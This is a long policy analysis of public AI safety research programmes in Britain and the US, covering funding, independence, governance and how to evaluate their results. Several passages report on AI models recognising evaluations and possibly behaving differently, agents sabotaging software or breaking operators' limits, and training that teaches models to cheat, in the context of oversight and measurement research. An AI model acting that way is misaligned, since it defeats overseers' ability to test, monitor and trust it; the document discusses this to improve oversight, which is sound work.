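At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped to develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to estimate how likely training is to produce a misaligned solution, and steer training away from it. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Any AI company would want such a change, so the project could advance AI capabilities even if it does nothing for alignment.

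These are aims rather than results. A one-year project that started when AISI announced the winners would finish in early 2027, so most final reports are probably not due yet.

### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 AISI planned to open a second round that summer, but by August it said on the fund's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It does expect to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason on the website, but a shortage of good applicants is unlikely to be the problem, since more than 700 applicants missed out in the first round.

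One possible reason is a shortage of people. AISI has lost Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, to Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. AISI may also have decided it was no longer needed as a funder, now that charities have so much more money for alignment research. Either would be a respectable reason, but researchers who spent the spring preparing for the second round would benefit from knowing which it was.

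The cancellation also makes AISI's grants look more like a series of experiments than a steady programme. Its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, dates from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and supported 20 projects. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the scheme aimed to make society more resilient as AI spreads through financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. A researcher might study, for instance, what happens to a market when many traders rely on the same model. The Alignment Project instead tries to make the model itself behave as people intend. One clear advantage of the earlier approach is that it could still reduce the damage if alignment research fails.

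The Challenge Fund came between the two. AISI opened it in March 2025 for research on problems such as the misuse of AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its budget as £5 million. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the largest was a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. Applicants had to propose research that wouldn't happen without the money, a test of additionality that the Alignment Project's five criteria don't include. AISI would do well to bring this test back if it funds alignment research again, because good teams it turns down now have a much better chance of getting money from a charity.

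### What the in-house team adds

AISI's own research can help it avoid unpromising grants. For example, it studies whether models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, AISI has less reason to fund an alignment method that relies on ordinary tests, and it can learn this without waiting for a published paper.

AISI also sees some models before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it held back because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Staff who do this work have a better idea than most academics of what next year's models will be able to do, which helps them judge whether a proposed method will soon be out of date. The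 grants don't seem to include early access to models, so a team's research sponsor may be its best source of this knowledge.

The testing work also helps with hiring. Many leading AI researchers have accepted large pay cuts to test unreleased models for the government, but few would join it to read grant applications. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bringing top technical talent into government among AISI's successes. AI safety is short of people who can choose good projects, so these hires may be worth more to the field than the £27 million.

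### What it costs

AISI can't match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. The limit seems to have more to do with what the civil service considers acceptable than with AISI's budget. Even if 100 people earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's funding for 2025/26. The extra £120 million therefore won't remove the limit by itself.

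Some staff describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay long. The leadership has also changed. AISI had an interim director in May 2026, but Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had become its directors by the time they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in May, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Some turnover is healthy, but a two-year research project could easily outlast the tenure of the sponsor who helped design it.

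AISI also depends on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to demand access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House withdrew its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

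Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI published its findings on Mythos only six days after the announcement, so a 17-day gap could easily cover the whole period in which its advice on a new model would be most useful. British ministers could pass a law requiring access, but it would be hard to enforce against American companies whose own government had told them to wait.

AISI's access is incomplete. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models, whereas AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but keep the details secret. Those details matter for alignment research because a single training choice may lead a model to learn to cheat.

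The grant fund gives AISI some protection if it loses access to a company's models, since most outside teams can do their research on models that are already public. But OpenAI and Anthropic also help pay for the Alignment Project, so in a serious dispute with either company, AISI could lose both access to that company's models and a source of grant money.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should concentrate on work that only it can do and avoid, for example, becoming a research funder. Their concern about staff time is reasonable. If each of the 101 shortlisted teams needed one day of a sponsor's time a week, the four weeks of help took AISI about 400 working days, or nearly two years of one expert's work. AISI also had to screen more than 800 applications, and its staff still have to follow 60 projects.

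Their alternative is for AISI to develop research agendas with ARIA, helping to set the priorities and lending its technical staff. This would keep much of the benefit, because AISI's knowledge is most valuable in choosing problems and improving proposals. Staff who could be testing a new model don't need to handle background checks, contracts and monthly payments. AI Forge already leaves its contracts to an outside administrator, and AISI could do the same. AISI's experts would still have to spend time sponsoring projects, but a charity with more money and fewer researchers would find that part of the Alignment Project hardest to copy.

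## Who should control the programme, and how can it stay independent?

A safety programme is independent if nobody can stop it from reporting that a popular AI system is dangerous or that its own favourite method has failed. No public programme is fully independent, because somebody has to pay for it and companies own the most capable models. It is probably best to divide the powers, so that ministers set the goal and the budget, technical experts choose the projects, and neither ministers nor companies can block publication. ARIA comes fairly close to this arrangement, but the American testing centre moved further away from it in 2026.

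### The White House and the testing centre

The Biden administration founded the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this change as more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation. Trump later ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Within two weeks, in the autumn of 2026, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the order.

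The turnover of directors has probably mattered more than the names. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has filled in since.

The centre's reporting line has also changed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report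 informally to a White House office. These accounts rely on anonymous sources and differ on how formal the arrangement is, but both indicate that the White House is gaining control of the centre.

The argument for the move is reasonable. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some outsiders think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Attention matters because test results are of little use if nobody with power reads them. Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. An informal reporting line makes such interference harder to detect, because Congress can demand a written order but may never learn about instructions given by phone.

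The centre already seems to face pressure over what it publishes. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. But NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, and the centre has since issued general guidance, so the halt seems to apply mainly to American models. The administration may have wanted to protect American companies from bad publicity, or to avoid telling rival states what the best models can do. The public can't tell which, so the lack of a report on a model is hard to interpret.

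The centre would have a conflict of interest even if the White House did not interfere. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to test American models for dangerous abilities and also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A published finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a strong argument for restricting it. A government can pursue both aims, but it would do better to assign them to different offices.

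### What a law would protect

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed the centre for 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. Even if fully funded, the bill would provide $120 million over six years, less than the £120 million Britain added to AISI's budget in October.

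A law that only created and funded the centre would make it harder to close, but wouldn't stop the White House from directing its staff. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal. These rules would also protect an incompetent director, and they might fail in court because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop presidents from firing officials. A duty to publish test results by a set date, with an exception for dangerous details, would probably last longer and would address the main problem more directly.

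AISI is part of DSIT and has no law of its own, so ministers could merge or close it without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, but it is still a directorate of the department. By contrast, the 2022 law that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving the agency for ten years. Ministers can appoint ARIA's chair and instruct the agency on national security, but ARIA chooses its own research. It is odd that AISI has less legal protection than ARIA, given that AISI tests the products of very powerful companies.

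Being inside government lets AISI's staff work with the intelligence agencies and brief ministers quickly, and an arm's-length body might lose some of these advantages. Parliament could keep AISI inside government and still give it a legal duty to publish and a director whom ministers couldn't remove for an unwelcome result.

### Companies can give money, but their models matter more

The Alignment Project depends partly on the companies whose systems it is meant to make safer, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. Companies know which problems arise in their newest models, often months before academics can see them, and their computing credits let small teams run experiments they could not otherwise afford. A company that has helped to pay for a method may also adopt it sooner. Companies sometimes favour stronger public testing as well. ABC News reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers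 to give CAISI more money and support.

One danger is that companies will shape the agenda. Each backer of the Alignment Project could score applications by its own criteria. Even if a company vetoed nothing, researchers who knew it was scoring applications would tend to propose work it liked, and few would ask OpenAI to fund research into whether it should delay its next model.

Researchers may also hesitate to criticise their funders. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies of drug and device trials and found that trials with industry sponsors were about 27% more likely to report favourable results. The bias is probably smaller in the Alignment Project, because drug companies usually sponsor tests of their own products, while AISI's fund pools money from many sources and uses an independent panel. But nobody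 seems to have measured it in AI safety.

Britain could easily do without the money. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a tenth of what AISI had planned to spend in a single year, and the extra £120 million would cover it more than 20 times. The government could also accept the money on stricter terms, with companies paying several years in advance and taking no part in scoring. Some would then give less, which seems acceptable.

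The AI Biosecurity Lab's independence would be much harder to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic may provide up to £200 million of its £300 million, mostly as credits for using their models. Replacing that would take more than three years of AISI's planned budget. The lab's purpose is to use AI against biological threats, not to judge its donors, so the dependence matters less. But its researchers might discover that a donor's model makes it easier to design a pathogen, and they would then have to report on a company that supplies much of what they work with. The government should get a written promise from both companies not to withdraw credits because of a finding. The lab should also keep doing some of its work on models that anyone can download, even if they are less capable.

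Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against depending too much on foreign technology giants. Civo competes with some of them, so he has an interest in this. But his concern has looked more reasonable since September 2026, when the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

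However much public money a programme receives, it will still depend on companies for access to their models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that AISI's tests have suffered from a lack of direct access to models' weights and training data. It also warns that the government may be overstating its access, because the arrangements are voluntary. A company that dislikes AISI's findings can send its next model late without complaining in public. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, even though the US government has far more power over American companies than Britain has.

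The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper argues that safety claims now rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. This overlooks government testers, though they also need the companies' consent. A clearinghouse could stop companies from picking and paying their own evaluators. But it would be an obvious target for lobbying, and accreditation could shut out new groups with better tests. Above all, it would need a law or a firm industry commitment to guarantee access to the models.

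### Security agencies and secrecy

American security agencies have gained influence over AI policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. Defence and intelligence agencies had already helped write the research agenda for AI Forge.

These agencies have a legitimate role because they know how hostile states attack computer systems, and they have secure buildings and staff trained to keep secrets. Some safety findings shouldn't be public. For example, if a tester finds a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus, publishing it before the company has fixed the problem would be reckless.

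Security agencies can also publish useful work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which CAISSI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and break their operator's limits or security measures. The practices include testing whether monitoring works, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. These practices are very close to control research, and anyone may circulate the document. So a security agency's involvement doesn't necessarily push a programme away from AI safety or into secrecy.

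However, security agencies may favour threats they can already demonstrate. CAISI says it focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A test can show that a model helps with a cyberattack today, but nobody can yet demonstrate how a much more capable model will behave, so agencies could put off research on that question every year in favour of more urgent work.

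The NSA also has two jobs that sometimes conflict, protecting American systems and breaking into foreign ones. In 2006 NIST adopted a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a secret weakness into it. NIST quickly advised against using the method and later removed it from the standard, but the affair damaged trust in NIST's standards, especially abroad. An agency that finds a reliable way to hijack AI agents will face a similar choice between telling the developers and keeping the method for itself.

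Open review is the usual protection against hidden weaknesses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Three months is long given how quickly AI changes, but it gives outsiders, including foreign ones, a chance to find mistakes.

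Secrecy also limits who can do the research. AI Forge requires its lead researchers to be American citizens or permanent residents. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about GLM-5.2, reports that the US government went further in June 2026 and restricted access to two of Anthropic's models to citizens. Such a rule keeps foreign safety researchers, including those in allied countries, away from some of the models they most need to study, and makes experiments harder for others to repeat.

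The programme should publish its research by default, because a safety method protects only the people who know about it. Officials could move dangerous details into a secret annex with an expiry date, and a few outsiders with security clearance could review each year what remained secret. This would take some time and create a small risk of leaks, but it seems worthwhile because an agency that decides alone what to withhold can easily mistake embarrassing findings for dangerous ones.

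### Who checks the researchers?

Researchers have interests too, and a director who has spent three years on one approach doesn't want to conclude that it was a mistake. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, could have the same difficulty, because a leading idea for Safeguarded AI builds on DARPA's HACMS programme, which she led. Fisher is highly qualified to judge the work, but she also has more reason than most people to believe in it. Somebody else should be able to see how ARIA makes decisions about it.

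British law gives outsiders little power to obtain information from ARIA. The government exempted the agency from the freedom-of-information law when it created it, arguing that requests would burden a small staff. DARPA, ARIA's model, must answer requests under the American equivalent. AISI is covered by the British law because it is part of a government department, though it can refuse requests for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

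ARIA's exemption saves time, and reviewers may be franker if they know that journalists can't obtain their comments. But the public knows how ARIA cancelled its £18 million award only because ARIA chose to publish an account of it. That account reflects well on the agency, which would have had less reason to publish if it had spent the money and got nothing. ARIA could keep its exemption and still publish a page of reasons each time it starts, redirects or stops a large piece of work, perhaps six months after the decision. Each page would take a few hours to produce.

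Parliament has some control over ARIA. Its committees can question the agency's leaders, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Britain's public spending watchdog, audits the agency's accounts. Auditors are good at checking whether an agency followed its rules and spent money as it said it would, but they are much less able to judge whether a branch of mathematics was a promising route to safe AI. For that, a committee would need technical advisers who receive no money from the programme.

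Hastings-Woodhouse suggests stronger checks for a government project to build AGI. At each checkpoint, one team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, working separately from the people responsible for reducing it. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its dangers. Technical staff could file a formal dissent, which the project would have to resolve rather than just record. A representative could argue the case so that the dissenter stayed anonymous. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, an American system that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

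A body that tests unreleased models might need an emergency line to the president, but a grant fund doesn't. Almost any programme could use the dissent procedure. The former officials who described CAISSI's new reporting line insisted on anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. If staff had a trusted way to object inside the government, they would rely less on former colleagues and reporters to raise their concerns. In a small team, though, colleagues may be able to work out who made an anonymous complaint.

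### One country, a coalition or a treaty

One country can start a programme faster than a group can, which is why nearly all existing programmes are national. A single government can also give its researchers secrets that it wouldn't share with 20 other governments. But a national programme depends on that country's politics. For example, CAISSI lost two directors in four months, and foreign governments had no say in it.

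A coalition fund spreads this risk. The Alignment Project is the closest example in AI safety, with money from British and Canadian public bodies, charities and companies. But AISI runs it, and it seems to have no separate organisation that could continue without AISI. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which has funded vaccine development since 2017, is a better model. Its money comes from governments and charities, but independent members hold eight of the 12 votes on its board and investors hold four. A similar fund for AI safety could accept money from AI companies but exclude them from the board. But its funders would have to give up some control, and governments rarely like paying for research they can't direct.

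The most ambitious option is a laboratory created by treaty. Its supporters usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by the name:

- Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed an international effort in 2017 because he thought AI research was stuck. Safety wasn't the main purpose.
- Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), describe an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models.
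- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), want one international body to be the only place in the world that may develop the most advanced AI.
- The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory in 2024 that would build trustworthy AI. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, several times CERN's own budget.
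- The European Commission launched a pilot called RAISE in 2025 with €107 million. It links existing researchers and resources instead of creating a new laboratory by treaty.

Only Ho and colleagues' safety project is clearly a safety research programme. The others would build AI, restrict who else may build it, or help scientists use it.

### What CERN's rules would and wouldn't solve

CERN's member states govern it through a council. Each state has one vote, but contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovenia. The council sets scientific policy, approves the budget and appoints a director-general, usually for five years. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, but large collaborations of universities and institutes design most of the experiments and pay for much of the equipment. CERN is therefore more a shared facility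 than a mission with one person in charge.

Two parts of CERN's founding convention matter for its independence. The first bars staff from taking instructions from any government, a protection that CAISSI lacks. The second says that CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

The second rule would be very hard to copy. CERN could promise openness because particle physics had little direct military use, but many governments see advanced AI as a source of military power. They would hesitate to share model weights with a laboratory with staff from 25 countries and a duty to publish. The voting rule is also a problem because the United States, which isn't a member of CERN, would probably refuse to put its best AI models under a council in which it had one vote among many.

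Physicists also needed CERN because no university or company could afford such large accelerators. In AI, private companies already own the expensive machines and employ the people who know how to use them. Ho and colleagues warn that a joint safety laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, and that companies might refuse it access in order to protect their commercial secrets and security.

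Treaty laboratories are also slow. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. ITER, an international fusion project set up by a 2006 agreement, is now due to begin research in 2034. A treaty doesn't entirely remove politics either, since CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

The most useful thing to copy from CERN is its rule that staff can't take instructions from any one government, which doesn't require a new laboratory. A group of friendly governments could fairly quickly set up a coalition fund with the same rule and require it to publish everything except dangerous details. NIST reports that AISI and CAISI have already carried out at least one joint exercise, so some of the working relationships exist. The fund would still depend on companies for access to models, but a company would find it harder to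 ignore several governments than one. A single change of minister also couldn't end the programme.

For now, most of the powers remain national. The British programmes divide them among more people than CAISSI does, where Congress provides the money but the administration controls almost everything else:

| Programme | Who sets the agenda | Who selects the work | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can stop work |
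|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Programme director | Programme director, after expert review | British government | Research teams and ARIA | Programme director, with the chief executive for large changes |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | AISI sets broad aims; researchers choose topics | AISI and other backers, with an independent panel | Governments, charities and companies | Mainly research teams | AISI, by withholding monthly payments |
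| AISI's own testing | AISI, under ministers | AISI | British government | AISI | Ministers; companies can also withhold models |
| AI Forge | White House, then agencies and companies | Governing Council | DARPA and the NSF | University teams, usually with open-source licences | Awards end after 12 months unless renewed |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department and White House | CAISSI | Congress | CAISSI, subject to the reported halt | Commerce Department and White House |

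## How could anyone tell whether a programme is working?

Whoever has the power to stop a safety programme needs a way to tell whether it is working. Researchers can test whether a method works on today's models, and officials can find out whether companies use it. It is harder to show that the research wouldn't have happened without public money, though following up the applicants that a programme turns down would be a cheap first step. Nobody can yet measure how much a programme has reduced the chance of a disaster.

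### There is no scale for alignment

Safety researchers have no accepted scale for how aligned or safe a frontier model is, unlike doctors testing a drug for high blood pressure, who can measure blood pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic evaluations are limited and not standardised even for the simpler question of whether AI agents are reliable.

Developers therefore have to combine many pieces of evidence into a qualitative judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. METR staff assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly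 because the models' capabilities were limited, and thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. If they are right, a funder can learn almost nothing from the low risk about whether alignment research has succeeded.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two AISI researchers, tested 12 models on 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did best.

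It is less clear whether models that can recognise a test behave differently because of it. In a test of AI-controlled robots, *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. But the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one case the model suspected a test and still took the hazardous action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This seems sensible, but a programme whose milestones depended on that assessment would have had no result to report for them.

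### Why easy numbers mislead

Programmes tend to report what they can count. AISI's 60 grants show that it found projects to fund, but not whether the research made AI safer. Paper counts are a slightly better measure, but they depend heavily on which topics are fashionable. The number of papers on RLHF rose about seventyfold in four years, which doesn't mean that safety improved by the same factor.

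Scores on safety benchmarks are one possible measure, but most benchmarks don't distinguish between minor and serious harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts a rude answer and instructions for making a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

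A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a situation arises. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so the model would comply with about six times as many hateful requests as requests about self-harm.

Some safety benchmarks reward behaviour that nobody wants. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and decides which were unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so it gives the same credit to an agent that refuses and one that is too incompetent to succeed. The small model Llama-3.1-8B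 came first of 18 on AgentHarm and second to last on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. A programme that could choose its benchmark after seeing the results could present this model as either very safe or very unsafe.

### Safetywashing

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capability (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

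| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
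| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS tracked general capability about as well as a typical capability test. A company could have raised its ETHICS score by training a larger model and announced the gain as progress on machine ethics.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. It works well for comparing two techniques on one model, but across different models it mostly reflects which one gets more answers right. A programme should therefore test the same model with and without its method, and report the effect on both capability and safety.

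These correlations are also a rough guide to additionality. If a property improves anyway as models grow, companies will probably deliver it without a grant. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, at least among those of 2024, so it was a better candidate for public money.

Later research supports the warning but shows a more complicated pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Tests of ethics and bias agreed more with capability tests than with one another. A test's format, such as whether another AI model graded the answers, predicted agreement better than its subject did. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

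One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym, then have to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

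### Four results to look for

A programme has reduced risk only if its method works, a developer uses it, and neither would have happened without the programme. Each of these needs different evidence, as does the fall in risk itself. For example, testing a monitor that catches AI agents sabotaging software can show that it works, but not that a developer uses it.

If a programme builds a monitor to catch sabotage by AI models, people outside the project should test it by planting sabotage that its designers haven't seen. They should measure the share it catches and the number of false alarms, then repeat the test on a newer model and let attackers adapt. The results would be much stronger evidence that the monitor works than a paper by its designers about last year's model.

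Use is easier to observe, provided companies cooperate. An evaluator should ask whether anyone acts on the monitor's alerts and what share of a company's agents it covers, since a company can truthfully announce that it has adopted a method that watches only 1% of its agents. Adoption may also take years, as it did with the verified software from HACMS, so a survey at the end of a one-year grant would miss most of it.

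To measure additionality, the difference a grant made, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without it. The research team's own opinion isn't enough, because few researchers will tell a funder they didn't need its money.

A fall in risk is the hardest result to show, because the worst accidents are rare or have never happened. If an AI agent completes n tasks without a serious incident, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious incident, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Even then, the estimate applies to future tasks only if the agent keeps behaving the same way, which alignment researchers doubt. Records of smaller incidents would help, but better monitoring finds more of them, so a successful programme could increase the number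 recorded at first.

Few projects will pass every stage. If, for illustration, each method has a 30% chance of working, a 40% chance of adoption if it works and a 50% chance that nobody else would have produced it, then only 6% of projects will make a difference, or about three or four in a fund of 60. Those few could justify the whole fund, but an evaluator who looked only at the average project might miss this.

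### Comparing near-winners with near-losers

Funders pick the applicants they expect to do best, so winners would probably outperform losers even if the grants achieved nothing. Economists often address this problem by comparing applicants who only just qualified for funding with those who only just missed it. The two groups should be very similar, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the money.

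Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, applied this method to US energy department grants for small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number. A typical competition had 11 applicants and one or two winners. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

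The first-stage grants, of up to $150,000, increased a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250%. They also raised the number of employees by about 19% and revenue by about 15%. An earlier paper, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that the grants raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

Second-stage grants of up to $1 million did much less per dollar. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no significant effect on employment or revenue. The evidence on second-stage grants is weaker because there were too few applicants to compare only those near the funding cutoff. First-stage grants also did less for firms that had won before, with each previous award reducing the effect on patents by about 20%. If AI safety is similar, a fund would add more by backing capable newcomers than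 by giving another grant to a well-known group.

The same method can compare ways of running a programme. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell summarises a study of US Air Force competitions. In some, the Air Force asked for a narrowly specified technology, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In others, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to patent, attract venture capital and see the military adopt its technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these.

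Mission-style programmes depend on officials giving research a direction, but a programme can set a firm goal and still leave the method open. ARIA's cybersecurity call, for example, lets teams propose what software to verify, so it is closer to open competitions than its mission label might suggest.

These results apply to small firms near the funding cutoff and may not hold for the strongest applicants. Patents are also a poor measure of success for alignment research, where the best outcome may be a free method that everyone copies.

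### Drawing lots among near-equals

A partial lottery can give a funder a cleaner comparison. Reviewers fund the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among those they can't choose between. Chance then makes the winners and losers alike on average, including in ways that no reviewer noticed. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery since 2022 to award small grants among all applications that meet its quality threshold, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

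New Zealand's health research funder began a similar scheme in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of its applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published 5% fewer papers than those who lost, but the plausible range ran from 33% fewer to 39% more. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that the grants were either useless or valuable.

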